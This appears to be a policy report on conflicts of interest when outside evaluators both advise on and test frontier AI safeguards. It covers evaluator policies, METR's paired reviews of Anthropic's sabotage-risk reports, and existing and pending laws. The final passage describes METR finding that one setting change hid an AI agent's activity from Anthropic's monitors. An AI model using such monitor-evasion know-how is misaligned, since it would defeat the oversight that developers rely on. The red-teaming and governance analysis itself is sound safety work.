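SecureBio, METR and Apollo Research have each published a statement on how they handle conflicts of interest. They disagree most about payment. METR refuses money from AI companies and even donations from employees of the leading ones, but it accepts free model access from the companies, which it uses for research and engineering as well as evaluations. SecureBio asks some companies to cover its costs and accepts nothing from others. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) argues that evaluators should be paid a fair market price, as in more established industries. Apollo won't take other grants or investments from a company it evaluates or expects to evaluate.

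| | SecureBio | METR | Apollo Research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment from developers | Sometimes covers costs; never depends on results | None, but free model access | Market rate; never depends on results |
| Shareholdings | Follows AEF-1 | No specific rule in its summary | Anyone with a financial interest steps aside |
| Personal ties | Discloses other relevant conflicts | Discloses conflicts it can't remove | No published rule |
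| Control of the text | Keeps control; developers can point out confidential business information | Has let developers approve or veto some reports | Refuses work that would misrepresent its results |
| Earlier work on the safeguard | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

METR's disclosures of shared offices and close relationships help readers judge whether a reviewer might want to go easy on a friend. They don't show whether the reviewer had suggested the precaution under review.

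The missing rule would matter most for Apollo, which built training environments for OpenAI's work against scheming. Under Apollo's four published rules, someone from that project could evaluate a later OpenAI model without mentioning the project in the report, unless they had a financial interest in OpenAI. Apollo says the four rules are some of the details of a longer internal policy. METR and SecureBio promise to disclose conflicts in general, so an evaluator at either who had done the same work would have to disclose it if the organisation considered it a conflict.

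SecureBio also intends to tell readers which of its tests it keeps private, which it shares with collaborators and which are public. This comes closer to addressing the problem, because it would show when a developer could have built a safeguard around a test it had already seen.

### METR's paired reviews

METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports show how an evaluator can disclose its influence in detail. When METR comments on a draft, Anthropic may revise the report, and METR then has fewer objections. In the first such review, of a report on Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, METR (2025) acknowledged that its exchanges with Anthropic had led to several revisions of both the report and the review. A reader of only the final documents couldn't easily tell how much METR had improved the report.

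In 2026 METR began publishing two reviews of each report, one of the version it first received and one of the revised version. The first pair concerned possible sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, meaning harmful actions that the model might take on its own. Anthropic sent a draft on 11 February, METR replied with a draft review on 25 February, and Anthropic sent a revised report on 3 March. During this exchange, METR asked for clarification or more information on more than two dozen points. METR (2026) recommends that readers use the review of the February version.

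According to the second review, METR removed two "significant" issues, its term for problems that cast meaningful doubt on a claim without affecting the report's main conclusion. It also removed six minor issues and one that Anthropic had already resolved privately. One significant issue was that Anthropic had based its argument mainly on reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for its actions, although dangerous goals could also arise at other stages. In the other, METR said Anthropic should state more clearly what abilities a model would need for sabotage, ideally in a testable form.

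In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which covers the February version, METR "mostly" agreed that models trained with Anthropic's current methods were unlikely to have dangerous goals. In the March review, it agreed without that qualification. Its overall conclusion both times was that the risk was very low but not negligible. If METR had published only the March review, readers would have seen a sounder argument and a more satisfied reviewer, without knowing that the reviewer had helped improve the argument.

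The second pair, published in May, covers a report on whether the same model could automate scientific research. Anthropic relied heavily on a survey of 16 employees and reported that none of them thought the model met the threshold for replacing an entry-level researcher. Five had at first given less reassuring answers, and Anthropic followed up with them. Anthropic told METR that one of the five had never directly answered the question.

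METR objected that "none of the participants" was inaccurate and supplied a more accurate sentence. According to METR's (2026) summary, its original review treated this as a significant issue with how Anthropic presented the evidence. In the updated version, *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), METR had no issues with the presentation because it expected Anthropic to make the correction. METR was approving a change it had asked for, before Anthropic had published it. This is a fairly harmless form of self-review, since anyone can check whether the sentence is now true. Both versions of the review conclude that the risk was very low but that Anthropic's evidence was inadequate to establish this.

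Readers of both published reviews still can't see everything that persuaded METR, because even the February review came after private correspondence that had changed METR's mind on some points. METR labels such changes. For example, it had a significant issue with Anthropic's evidence on whether its training rewarded models for seeking power, but downgraded the issue to minor after Anthropic privately sent more results.

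Anthropic could also have vetoed either pair of reviews but didn't. The only redaction was a minor point in the March review that METR reworded to reveal less about how Anthropic had trained the model. METR was free to say publicly that it was reviewing the reports, so people would at least have noticed if a review had never appeared. METR wants future agreements to let developers request redactions but not block publication.

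The pairs show how METR influenced a report, but its recommendations can also affect safeguards. In the March review, METR recommended that Anthropic extend monitoring of its programming agent, Claude Code, from 10% coverage to nearly 100%. According to METR's *Updates*, a METR staff member then published the results of a three-week attempt to get past some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems, and in October METR reviewed part of Anthropic's next risk report. If Anthropic had extended the monitoring on METR's advice and cited it as a reason for confidence, METR would have been judging a precaution it had recommended. A reader could discover this with some searching through METR's earlier publications.

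METR has also published advice on its own. In October 2025, it released its recommendations on OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss and described how OpenAI had followed up on them. METR or a later evaluator could link to such a record in one sentence.

### Why a warning may not be enough

Disclosure helps only if readers know how to use it, and one experiment suggests that they often don't. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, asked people to estimate the value of coins in jars. The estimators saw each jar briefly from a distance and earned more for accurate estimates. Each also received advice from someone who could examine the jar closely.

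Some advisers earned more if the estimate was accurate, and they suggested about $16 on average. Others earned more if the estimate was high, and disclosing this incentive made their advice more biased. They suggested about $20 when the estimators didn't know about the incentive and about $24 when they did.

The estimators trusted advisers less when the conflict was disclosed. Their average estimate was about $6 below the advice, compared with about $3 below it without disclosure. But the advice was $4 higher with disclosure, so the extra caution didn't cancel the extra bias. The average estimate was about $18 with disclosure, $17 without it, and $14 when the adviser had no conflict.

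Cain and colleagues suggested two reasons why disclosure might make advice worse. Advisers may exaggerate because they expect people to discount what they say. They may also feel that warning people leaves them morally freer to pursue their own interests. The first reason hardly applies to the biologist, who isn't trying to push readers towards a particular number. The second might apply, because the biologist may feel more comfortable calling a borderline answer a near miss after telling readers about the March advice.

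Readers of a safety report usually haven't examined the safeguard themselves. If the report states only that "the evaluator previously advised the developer", they don't know whether to ignore the result, trust it slightly less, or worry only about certain attacks. They need to know which parts of the safeguard came from the evaluator and whether anyone else checked them.

Disclosure can work better when people can avoid the conflict of interest. In *Nothing to Declare*, Sah and Loewenstein (2014) ran three experiments with real money in which advisers could choose whether to accept a conflict. Advisers who had to disclose a conflict were more likely to turn it down, and so were those who could choose whether to disclose. They apparently preferred to report having none.

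This effect would depend on the options an AI evaluator has. An institute with 30 testers could respond to a disclosure rule by sending someone to the June test who had no part in the March advice. A two-person group couldn't, and might refuse to advise in March to have nothing to disclose in June. The experiments concerned financial incentives, so people might not make the same effort to avoid reviewing their own work.

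### A specimen disclosure

Joint technical projects can record who did what without unusual effort. The international network of AI safety institutes has published reports on three joint testing exercises, which Adan and colleagues used to classify the role of each of the ten member institutes. In one exercise, for instance, Kenyan researchers wrote new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation and translated test data into Kiswahili, but there is no record of them running the models. Evaluators could describe their part in designing a safeguard just as specifically.

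For the March and June example, with invented figures, the public statement might read:

> In March, a biologist on our team advised the developer on this filter by email, without pay, recommending 40 topics to block and a way of handling questions that users split over several messages. The developer adopted the method for split questions and 34 of the topics. It rejected the other six because blocking them would have stopped too many harmless questions. In June, the same biologist and a colleague who had no part in the advice tested the finished filter for ten days. Of their 600 attempts, 450 concerned the 34 adopted topics and 60 used split questions. The biologist scored nine of the resulting answers as dangerous and three more as near misses. Two testers from another organisation, who had not seen the March advice or our attacks, attacked the same version for five days. They did not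 try split questions. They found two further dangerous answers, both on a topic missing from the March list. They also scored our 12 answers without knowing our scores, and counted two of the three near misses as dangerous. The developer read this statement before publication and asked only that we remove the names of the topics, which we did.

Without this statement, readers of the June report might learn only that nine of 600 attempts had succeeded. They also learn from the statement that three-quarters of the attempts concerned topics the biologist had put on the list, that outsiders soon found a topic missing from it, and that the biologist's scoring was somewhat lenient. Counting the two disputed answers as successes raises the total from nine to 11, a small change that might matter if the developer had set ten as its limit.

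The statement also shows that nobody independent tested the method for split questions, so all the evidence for it comes from the team whose member recommended it. Readers who rely on the filter mainly to stop that kind of attack should be cautious. Self-review is less of a concern for the six rejected topics, because the biologist had argued for blocking them and the developer had refused.

Naming the biologist would make it easier to trace their advice through later tests, but it could expose someone who works on dangerous subjects to harassment or pressure. A consistent job title or code would let readers connect the reports without a name. The report should still state whether the biologist also scored the answers.

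### What confidentiality would leave out

The biologist would probably have signed a confidentiality agreement before seeing the filter, and parts of the sample disclosure might breach it. Some details should also stay secret for everyone's safety. From a full list of blocked topics, a malicious user could learn what the designers considered dangerous and what they forgot. If the filter reads the last ten messages together, publishing that number would encourage attackers to spread a question over 11 messages.

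Evaluators already withhold some sensitive details. The UK AI Security Institute summarises the Canadian AI Safety Institute's position as openness about an evaluation's purpose and methods, with "selective disclosure" of sensitive material such as data on weapons or insights into jailbreaks. The Canadian institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?* argues that a clear statement of purpose helps readers judge whether the evaluator's choices suited it. To judge those choices, readers also need to know about any earlier advice the evaluator gave on the safeguards. An evaluator can usually disclose that it gave advice without revealing what the advice was. Anthropic, for example, disclosed that the NNSA had provided indicators for its nuclear classifier but did not reveal them.

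Commercial secrets are harder to disclose. A developer may not want to publish that it rejected six topics, because competitors would learn how it balances safety against convenience, and critics would know where to look. It may not even want anyone to know that it asked for advice. METR's (2026) policy sorts information into six levels of confidentiality and covers relationships with developers as well as technical details. At the most restricted level, only the researchers directly involved know which developer they are working with, and they refer to the model by a codename.

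This secrecy protects unreleased models, but it could also hide a dual role inside the evaluator's own organisation. A colleague choosing the June team may not know that one candidate advised on the filter in March, and the candidate may not be allowed to tell them. Apollo likewise gives every new project its highest level of secrecy by default. At either organisation, one person could keep a private register of earlier advice and check it before each evaluation, without telling other staff what the projects were.

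Before the March advice begins, while either side can still walk away, the agreement should settle what the evaluator can publish. By June, the developer may dislike the results and could object to the disclosure to delay the report. The agreement could guarantee the evaluator's right to publish that it gave advice, when it did so, which kinds of safeguard the advice concerned, and whether the people who advised also ran the test. The details could go in an annex for a government institute or another reviewer with permission to see them.

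An evaluator that has to leave something out can still tell readers whether the omission matters. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* begins by stating that, except where noted, no redacted information was important to its conclusions. An evaluator could make a similar statement about its earlier work on a safeguard, but someone other than the person who gave the omitted advice should decide whether it was important.

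## Separation rules for AI evaluation

Some lawmakers and developers have gone beyond disclosure and written rules on who may assess an AI system. Several of these rules would bar someone who advised on a safeguard from testing it three months later. But those already in force apply to hiring software, online platforms and certain regulated products, not to the safeguards of the most capable models. The rules for those safeguards mostly concern money and control, and California's ban on auditors judging their own work doesn't take effect until 2029.

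### Rules already in force

Since July 2023, New York City has enforced a law on software that helps employers decide whom to hire or promote. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The city's rules exclude any auditor who "is or was involved in using, developing, or distributing" the tool, with no time limit and no exception for unpaid work. That wording would probably disqualify the biologist, unless a few emails of advice didn't count as being involved in development.

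The bias audit requires little judgement. The auditor divides the rate at which the tool selects one group by the rate for the group it selects most often. If it selects 30% of women and 40% of men, the ratio for women is 0.75, and any competent auditor with the same data should get the same answer. Red-teaming, which the city's rule doesn't cover, requires far more judgement.

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires the largest online platforms and search engines to pay for a yearly audit of their compliance with its obligations, including those on illegal content. Article 37 disqualifies any organisation that has provided "non-audit services related to the matters audited" in the 12 months before the audit. The auditor must also promise not to provide such services for 12 months afterwards, so it cannot sell fixes for the faults it has just reported. If this rule covered AI filters,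 it would prevent the June test but allow one that began the following April.

The EU's AI Act sets stricter rules for notified bodies, the organisations that check some high-risk AI systems, such as certain facial recognition systems, before they go on sale. These rules have applied since August 2025. Under Article 31, neither the body nor the staff who carry out an assessment may be "directly involved in the design, development, marketing or use" of high-risk AI systems. They also may not do anything that might conflict with their independent judgement, particularly consultancy. Notified bodies don't assess general-purpose models such as Claude or GPT, but under a similar rule the biologist would have had to choose between advising developers and assessing their products.

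Developers of the most capable general-purpose models can show that they meet the AI Act's requirements by following a voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025. Those who sign it agree, with some exceptions, to have independent external evaluators test these models for the most serious risks. Under the code, evaluators are independent if they don't depend on the developer for money, operations or management and the developer doesn't control their conclusions, so the unpaid biologist would qualify.

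Under one of the code's exceptions, a developer can go without external evaluation if it searches early, for instance through a public call lasting 20 business days, and still can't find a qualified evaluator. In a specialised field, excluding everyone who had ever advised the developer might therefore leave the model with no external evaluation.

### State laws that start in 2028 and 2029

From January 2028, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires developers of frontier models with annual revenue above $500 million to hire a third party each year to audit their compliance with the act, including whether they followed their own published safety frameworks. The act rules out an auditor if either side "has a financial interest in the other party", so the biologist could do the audit. Auditors must also follow generally accepted auditing standards.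 In accounting, these come with limits on auditors reviewing their own work, but the act doesn't specify which standards apply to AI.

The Illinois act might at least reveal the March advice. The audit report must list the people involved and any conflicts of interest they have, and the developer must publish it, with redactions, within 30 days of receiving it. Someone would still have to decide that unpaid advice counts as a conflict.

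The June test would probably be something the Illinois auditor reads about, rather than the audit itself. A developer's framework must describe how it uses third parties to assess "the effectiveness of mitigations", but the act doesn't require those third parties to be independent. When the developer releases a new model, it must also summarise how far third-party evaluators were involved in assessing the risks. It could meet this requirement by reporting that a biologist tested the filter in June, without mentioning the biologist's work on it in March.

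A California law enacted in September 2026 addresses self-review. From January 2029, anyone who conducts a "covered AI audit" must register with the state. According to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), registered auditors may not evaluate their own work, including anything they "materially designed, developed, implemented, or operated for the auditee". The ban has no time limit, and because a registered auditor can be a whole firm, it would apparently also stop the biologist's colleagues from running the June test.

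It would stop the biologist only if advice counts as material design. Advice probably would count in the specimen disclosure above, because the developer adopted most of what the biologist recommended. A private firm that had supplied the indicators for Anthropic's nuclear classifier, as the NNSA did, would be an even clearer case. A red-teamer who only handed over transcripts of successful attacks would probably remain eligible.

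A developer might avoid the ban by not calling the June test an audit. The law covers audits of the controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. California already requires large frontier developers to follow their published safety frameworks, so the law could well cover an audit of a filter that a developer promised in its framework. It might not cover a week of red-teaming, and it doesn't define the difference between testing and auditing.

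California's rules are looser for former employees than for former advisers. A firm can't assign someone to an audit if, in the previous 12 months, they held a job at the developer with material responsibility for what is being audited. After that year, a former employee could apparently audit a filter they had built, because the registered auditor is their new firm, which did no work on it. A firm that had designed the same filter as a consultant would still be barred from auditing it.

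Licensed accountants can follow their own profession's standards instead of the law's independence rules. Those standards also treat self-review as a threat to independence, but they rely partly on accountants weighing threats against precautions, which leaves more to their judgement than a flat ban does.

The California law does little to reveal whether an auditor previously advised the company it audits. The auditor's report goes to the company and doesn't have to mention past work. The public registry will describe each auditor's services, certifications and procedures, but it doesn't have to list clients. Anyone can report misconduct, and the state can remove an auditor that breaks the rules, but people can't report the March advice if they don't know about it.

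A companion law directs the same state agency to set criteria by January 2028 for designating "independent verification organizations". As quoted in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), it requires the agency to consider whether an applicant manages its conflicts of interest and has "no operational or management dependence" on the company it assesses. The biologist could meet these criteria, though the agency can add stricter ones. The agency's working groups must include engineers from competing AI companies as well as AI safety experts, so people from both sides of an evaluation will advise on how independent evaluators should be from the companies they assess.

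Developers in California will not have to hire one of these organisations. However, if someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit that followed a standard identified under this law will be relevant but not conclusive evidence. A lawsuit could also let the other side obtain the March emails and question the biologist about them.

### Bills without detailed rules

According to Kalkar and colleagues, the FRONTIER Act, a bill in the US Congress, would require very large developers to be assessed every six months by verification organisations licensed through the Department of Commerce. A Republican and a Democrat introduced the bill in July 2026, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists it as pending before a House committee. The sponsors' summary, Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), puts an under secretary, whose post doesn't exist yet, in charge of licensing.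 According to *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, this official would also write the rules on conflicts of interest. Those rules would determine whether the biologist could run the June test.

The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a discussion draft from June 2026, would have CAISI license most of the verification organisations. CAISI already tests safeguards and advises developers on them, so these organisations might have to assess safeguards that their licensor had helped to improve. Kalkar and colleagues recommend that a licensing body carry out no evaluations itself. The draft would also protect the organisations from lawsuits except for wilful misconduct, so an evaluator that honestly overlooked a flaw in its own advice would face little legal risk.

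An Ohio bill from December 2025 would license only organisations that can demonstrate their independence from the AI industry. That requirement could exclude anyone who advises developers, even without pay, or only those who take the industry's money, depending on how broadly it is read.

### Anthropic's criteria for outside reviewers

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), whose version 3.4 took effect on 8 July, sets out who may review the company's risk reports. Reviewers need experience with evaluations for dangerous abilities, and they need incentives to be candid. The policy says Anthropic should not, for example, choose a team whose revenue, reputation and success depend entirely on continued work with Anthropic and similar companies.

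The policy also excludes reviewers with conflicts of interest. "At a minimum", the reviewing organisation can't have a financial interest in Anthropic, and neither can the people doing the review or anyone above them in the organisation. Those people also can't share a home with anyone at Anthropic or have family or romantic ties to them.

The biologist would meet the criteria on money and personal ties. The policy doesn't mention earlier work on the safeguards or require reviewers to disclose it, although the words "at a minimum" leave room to reject someone for it. In April, Anthropic (2026) changed the policy to require its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees with no financial stake in the company, to approve the choice of reviewers. The trustees could ask about earlier advice before approving a reviewer, but the policy doesn't require them to.

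These criteria apply to full outside reviews, which Anthropic has to arrange only if the trust requests one, or if a report covers models that cross the company's threshold for automating AI research and omits so much that outsiders can't judge its conclusions. The criteria also cover only the people who review the report, not those who run the tests it cites. The report could cite the biologist's June test as evidence that the filter works, and the reviewer would have to think to ask who helped design the filter.

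The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework both provide for outside testing in some circumstances, but neither lists conflicts of interest that would disqualify a tester. Anthropic's criteria are therefore stricter, though they don't cover self-review either.

### When recommendations become safeguards

Under its policy, Anthropic asks reviewers for recommendations on "further reducing identified risks". This makes good use of their expertise, but it can create self-review. If Anthropic adopts a recommendation and cites it in its next report as a reason for confidence, the same reviewer may have to judge a precaution it proposed. This could happen with METR's advice on monitoring Claude Code.

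Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months, so the overlap could grow quickly. If a reviewer makes four recommendations on each report and Anthropic adopts half of them, the fifth report could rely on eight precautions the reviewer proposed. A danger the reviewer overlooked in the first report may well go unmentioned in all five.

Outside experts can also shape a report before its formal review. Anthropic usually asks trusted outsiders for feedback on a draft, and its policy doesn't prohibit the same people from reviewing the finished report.

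Several laws have the same effect. The California law reproduced by CalMatters requires auditors to describe, where appropriate, measures that "would reasonably address the deficiency". The Illinois General Assembly requires audit reports to include any recommendations for improving compliance. Under the Digital Services Act, auditors who aren't fully satisfied must recommend specific measures and a timetable. Certifiers of management systems, by contrast, are not allowed to recommend specific solutions.

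California's requirement that auditors make recommendations is hard to reconcile with its ban on self-review. An auditor who recommends in 2029 that a filter should read whole conversations may have to assess the altered filter in 2030. If the recommendation counts as material design, auditors who comply with the requirement will disqualify themselves from the next audit. If it doesn't, an auditor could specify a repair in detail and approve it a year later. The state agency can settle this through regulations. For example, it could let auditors return if they named a weakness and several possible remedies, but exclude those who specified the design that the developer then built.

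Developers have good reasons to use the same reviewer again. A reviewer who knows the previous report can quickly see what has changed, and the developer shares its secrets with fewer people. The Frontier Model Forum also favours repeated rounds of feedback.

Anthropic could keep most of these benefits without changing its policy, which lets it split a review among several organisations by expertise. It could give the sections on recommendations it adopted to a reviewer who hadn't proposed them, and leave the rest to the original reviewer.

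### Separation inside a developer

Under Anthropic's policy, the company's own experts assess the risks and draft the report, other employees comment on it, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve it. The officer is also responsible for carrying out the policy, settling questions about its meaning, and approving decisions on developing and releasing models. When the officer approves a report that finds the company's precautions adequate, they are therefore partly judging their own work.

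Anthropic has several checks on this. At least 200 employees receive the unredacted report. Staff can anonymously report possible breaches of the policy to an executive who doesn't answer to the officer, or to a board member if the complaint is about the officer. The board and the trust must also approve any report in which Anthropic justifies going ahead largely by arguing that other companies' models pose similar risks anyway.

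About once a year, Anthropic also commissions an outside review of whether it followed its own procedures. The review would detect a skipped step, but it doesn't cover whether the resulting decisions were right.

For its 2025 report on the risk of sabotage by its models, Anthropic had its Alignment Stress-Testing team review other teams' work, and published that review alongside METR's. People who didn't write a report have less reason to defend it, so this is better than having the writers' own manager approve it. But the reviewers and writers still worked for the same company, and colleagues who work on similar problems are likely to share some blind spots. A team that regularly advises its colleagues will also gradually have more of its own work to defend.

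Jonas Schuett, a researcher on AI governance, argued in 2023 that frontier developers need a more formal arrangement, an internal audit function that checks the company's risk management and reports directly to the board instead of to senior managers. Many large companies already have one. The profession's standards presume that internal auditors can't be objective about an activity they were responsible for in the previous 12 months, so an engineer who built a filter in March couldn't audit it in June. It's less clear whether someone who had only advised on the filter could audit it, and the two experiments on internal auditors produced conflicting results on how much such advice affects judgement.

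Anthropic also plans to improve its internal red-teaming until it is better at finding potential jailbreaks than all the participants in its bounty programmes combined. This would probably strengthen its filters, but the company might then see less need for outside testers.

### Two proposals for a new profession

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose that private auditors use confidential information to check developers' safety claims. To keep the auditors independent, the plan includes compulsory disclosure of financial relationships, standard contract terms that prevent developers from shopping around for a favourable auditor, and cooling-off periods for people who move between the industry and auditing in either direction. A cooling-off period would delay an engineer who left a developer to become an auditor, but it would not apply to the biologist,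 who never changed jobs.

Brundage and colleagues also propose four levels of assurance to show how much confidence an audit deserves. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on what the developer tells them. At the highest, which isn't yet feasible, they could rule out significant deception by the developer. A high level doesn't protect against self-review, though readers might assume it does. The biologist could read every internal document, establish that nobody at the company had lied, and still overlook a topic missing from the March list.

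Brundage and colleagues' plan could even lead to more self-review. They want auditors to combine periodic assessments with continuous monitoring, and to include recommendations in their reports. An auditor who follows a system all year has more chances to suggest changes, and then has to monitor the results. The plan also calls for a nonprofit body to oversee the auditors and withdraw accreditation from bad ones. That body could write the missing rule on auditors' earlier advice.

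Kalkar and colleagues (2026) address advice more directly, recommending, on the logic of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, that verification organisations not sell repairs or advice to the companies they evaluate. A ban on selling advice would not cover the biologist, who gave it for free. But their system would make the June assignment less likely, because a separate fund administrator would consider conflicts of interest when choosing the evaluator, and would pay it from compulsory fees. The developer could object to an evaluator with a documented conflict, but would have little reason to if it had liked the March advice.

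They would also limit what evaluators tell developers about a serious flaw. The evaluator would describe the problem and the evidence needed to show that the developer had fixed it, but wouldn't have to propose a repair. After the developer made one, the same evaluator would test the system again and check that the repair hadn't caused related problems. This reduces the risk that evaluators approve their own designs, but later rounds of testing can still look misleadingly clean, as they can whenever a system is fixed and retested.

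If the company disputed a finding, a panel with no part in the original evaluation would examine it. This would do little about flaws that the evaluator and the developer both missed, because both would believe the safeguard works and have nothing to dispute. The proposal's reserve of money for repeat tests, which neither the companies nor the original evaluator could block, would be more useful. The administrator would release the money according to published signs of risk, so a second team could test a dangerous model's safeguards even when everyone was satisfied with the first result.

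### How each rule would treat the biologist

The last column of the table assumes, for comparison, that each rule applied to the June test, although several cover something else.

| Rule | Status | What it covers | Effect on the June test |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York City hiring rules | In force | Bias audits of hiring tools | Stops it, if advice counts as involvement in development |
| Digital Services Act, Article 37 | In force | Audits of the largest platforms and search engines | Stops it until 12 months after the advice |
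| EU AI Act, Article 31 | In force | Bodies that check high-risk systems | Stops it |
| EU Code of Practice | In force, voluntary | External evaluations of the most capable models | Allows it |
| Anthropic's policy, version 3.4 | In force, company policy | Outside reviews of risk reports | Allows it, unless Anthropic or its trust objects |
| Illinois act | Passed; audits start in 2028 | Yearly audits of large frontier developers | Allows it; reveals the advice if someone counts it as a conflict |
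| California SB 813 | Passed; criteria due by 2028 | Designation of verification organisations | Allows it, unless the state adds stricter criteria |
| California AB 1405 | Passed; starts in 2029 | Audits of controls needed to comply with state law | Stops it, if the advice counts as material design |
| FRONTIER Act | Bill in Congress | Twice-yearly assessments of very large developers | Depends on later regulations |
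| Brundage and colleagues | Proposal | Audits of frontier developers | Allows it |
| Kalkar and colleagues | Proposal | Evaluations by verification organisations | Limits it, because the developer can't choose the evaluator |

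## Adding a second, independent test

A developer can take the biologist's advice in March and still get an independent test in June if someone else runs it. A ban would also protect the test, but the developer would lose the advice. But a second test requires two qualified evaluators instead of one, and they are hard to find.

### A shortage of people and time

Freedman's estimate of a few dozen organisations covers every kind of evaluation, so probably far fewer can test a safeguard against biological weapons. If Bloomfield is right that experts' careers tend to cross, a second tester with no ties to the developers may also have little relevant experience.

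Time is just as scarce. SecureBio had four working days with Astra, while 20 are often necessary according to AEF-1. If two teams split those four days, each would get two. They could work in parallel, but the developer would then have to support both just before a release. Kasten, who described the short notice evaluators get, expects the problem to get worse. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power" and can almost dictate terms.

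For the best-known evaluators, money is less of an obstacle than finding skilled staff. METR announced in August that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. Embedded evaluation will need the same skilled people as other testing, and *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* warns that organisations may have to move staff off pre-release testing to place them inside developers.

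Anka Reuel of Stanford pointed out to NPR that universities, government agencies and civil society groups can also evaluate models. But Adan and colleagues argue that evaluators are independent only if they can run and repeat tests themselves, and that developers and a few rich countries control most of what evaluators need to do this. A university biologist who writes questions for the developer to run may have an open mind, but has to trust the developer's report of the model's answers.

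### Two teams in one organisation

The cheapest arrangement is for one evaluation organisation to keep separate teams for advice and testing. The biologist advises in March, a colleague on the other team tests in June, and a manager who had no part in the advice approves the report. The organisation already has a contract and secure access to the model, so the main extra expense is paying for the time the second person needs to learn how the filter works.

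Splitting advisers and testers into separate teams limits a small group more than a large one. A group with four biologists that puts two on each team can no longer have three of them attack the same filter. METR disclosed to NPR's readers that its conflict-of-interest policy balances "required skills and potential bias". Such a policy may let an adviser also test the safeguards when no one else has the required skill.

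As in any firm with separate branches, the June tester has no advice of their own to defend but may share the adviser's blind spots and be reluctant to embarrass a colleague. Withholding the March advice from the tester until the test is over would help a little, because the tester would have to choose attacks without it.

According to Clubic, even METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects can't see what METR's embedded team there is doing. This barrier seems to be meant for confidentiality, but it could also let METR choose testers who know nothing of the embedded team's suggestions. However, *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends that colleagues who aren't embedded periodically review the embedded team's findings, and they can't do that properly without seeing the evidence. METR would have to give a few reviewers access to the evidence and then keep them off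 later independent tests.

### Handing the final test to someone else

An outside organisation offers more separation. Once the adviser has finished and the developer has stopped changing the filter, a team that has never worked on it attacks that version. The developer should give the team the design documents and show it which part of the filter blocked each attempt, so that it doesn't waste days working this out. The team should not see the adviser's attacks yet, since they would steer it towards ideas the adviser has already tried.

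After the new team finishes its own search, it can read the adviser's record, try whatever both teams neglected, and rescore the adviser's borderline cases. In the sample disclosure above, no independent tester tried split questions, and spending a final day comparing records would have exposed that gap.

The newcomers also have to design their own test. In the joint exercises of the international network of AI safety institutes, Adan and colleagues found cases of "execution without design", in which an institute ran tests that others had written. Rerunning a test can catch mistakes in how the first team ran or scored it. But if the biologist left a topic off the list in March, a second organisation that uses the biologist's questions will leave it out too.

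Handover is most likely to fail when the new team finds a flaw. Suppose the team breaks the filter in June and the developer repairs it. Nobody independent has tested the repaired version, which is the one people will use, and the new team has become an adviser on it. Sending the filter back to the same team would start another cycle of fixing and retesting, and sending it to a third team would use up another independent evaluator.

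A developer can quickly run out of fresh evaluators. Suppose it releases a model every two months, wants a different organisation for each final test, and makes each one wait a year before returning. It then needs six organisations for each type of danger. If only four are qualified, two releases a year go without an independent test. The developer could save the fresh teams for releases where the safeguard has changed substantially or where the case for release depends on the safeguard.

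Developers could also swap evaluators. One organisation would advise Anthropic and test OpenAI's safeguards, while another did the reverse. This needs no additional organisations, because each would still do one advisory job and one test. The American programme for certifying defence contractors already lets people advise some clients and assess others. The main difficulty is secrecy. Clubic reports that Anthropic withholds its models' architecture from METR's embedded team partly because evaluators may also work for other companies. Swapping would also help less if the two developers had built similar filters on the advice of the same few experts.

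### Tests that developers can't train on

A holdout test is one that an evaluator keeps secret from everyone who builds or tunes the safeguard. SecureBio has sets of tasks that it shares with no outside organisation, and it regularly compares models' results on these with results on its other tasks. If a model refuses 95% of the dangerous requests in the shared set but only 75% of equally difficult ones in the secret set, its developer has probably fitted the safeguard to the shared set, whether on purpose or not.

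SecureBio also bars firms from training on any part of its evaluations. For private tests outside the holdout set, it doesn't give them solutions or scoring information. It reports only overall results, so that developers can't tell which tasks to work on. It adds canary strings, distinctive pieces of text that make it easier to detect when a task has leaked.

These precautions cost much less than hiring a second team, because SecureBio can use the same tasks on many models. But a secret test still covers only what its writers thought of. If the biologist writes both the shared and the secret questions, a topic missing from one set will probably be missing from the other. The two scores will agree, but this will show only that the filter handles the topics the biologist knows about equally well in both sets.

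An adviser who knows what is in a secret test can also reveal it through their advice. A biologist who wrote the holdout questions in February would find it hard not to recommend blocking the same topics in March. SecureBio's rule keeps the tasks from external organisations but doesn't cover its own staff. An evaluator that also gives advice would need to keep its advisers away from the holdout set, so it would again need two teams.

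Even an overall score reveals something about the secret questions if the developer sees it often enough. Suppose 20 versions of a filter each have an 80% chance of blocking each of 100 secret questions. If their results are independent, the best of the 20 will score about 87% on average. A developer that picks this version gains seven points without improving the filter or seeing a question. Evaluators can prevent this by running the holdout test once, on the version the developer intends to release, and writing new questions before the next release.

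Fixed questions also can't simulate an attacker who changes tactics after each refusal. A holdout test is therefore a useful check on a red-team exercise run by people who didn't design the filter, but it is a poor replacement for that exercise.

### Evaluators inside the developer

Testing is hardest to separate from safeguard design when evaluators are embedded with the developer, because the closeness that lets them find flaws also draws them into fixing them. In March 2026, METR spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's internal monitoring and found that changing a single setting disguised an AI agent's activity so that the monitors were unlikely to check it. METR described this flaw as "highly non-obvious" to anyone who didn't know Anthropic's infrastructure, so an outsider testing the model remotely would probably have missed it.

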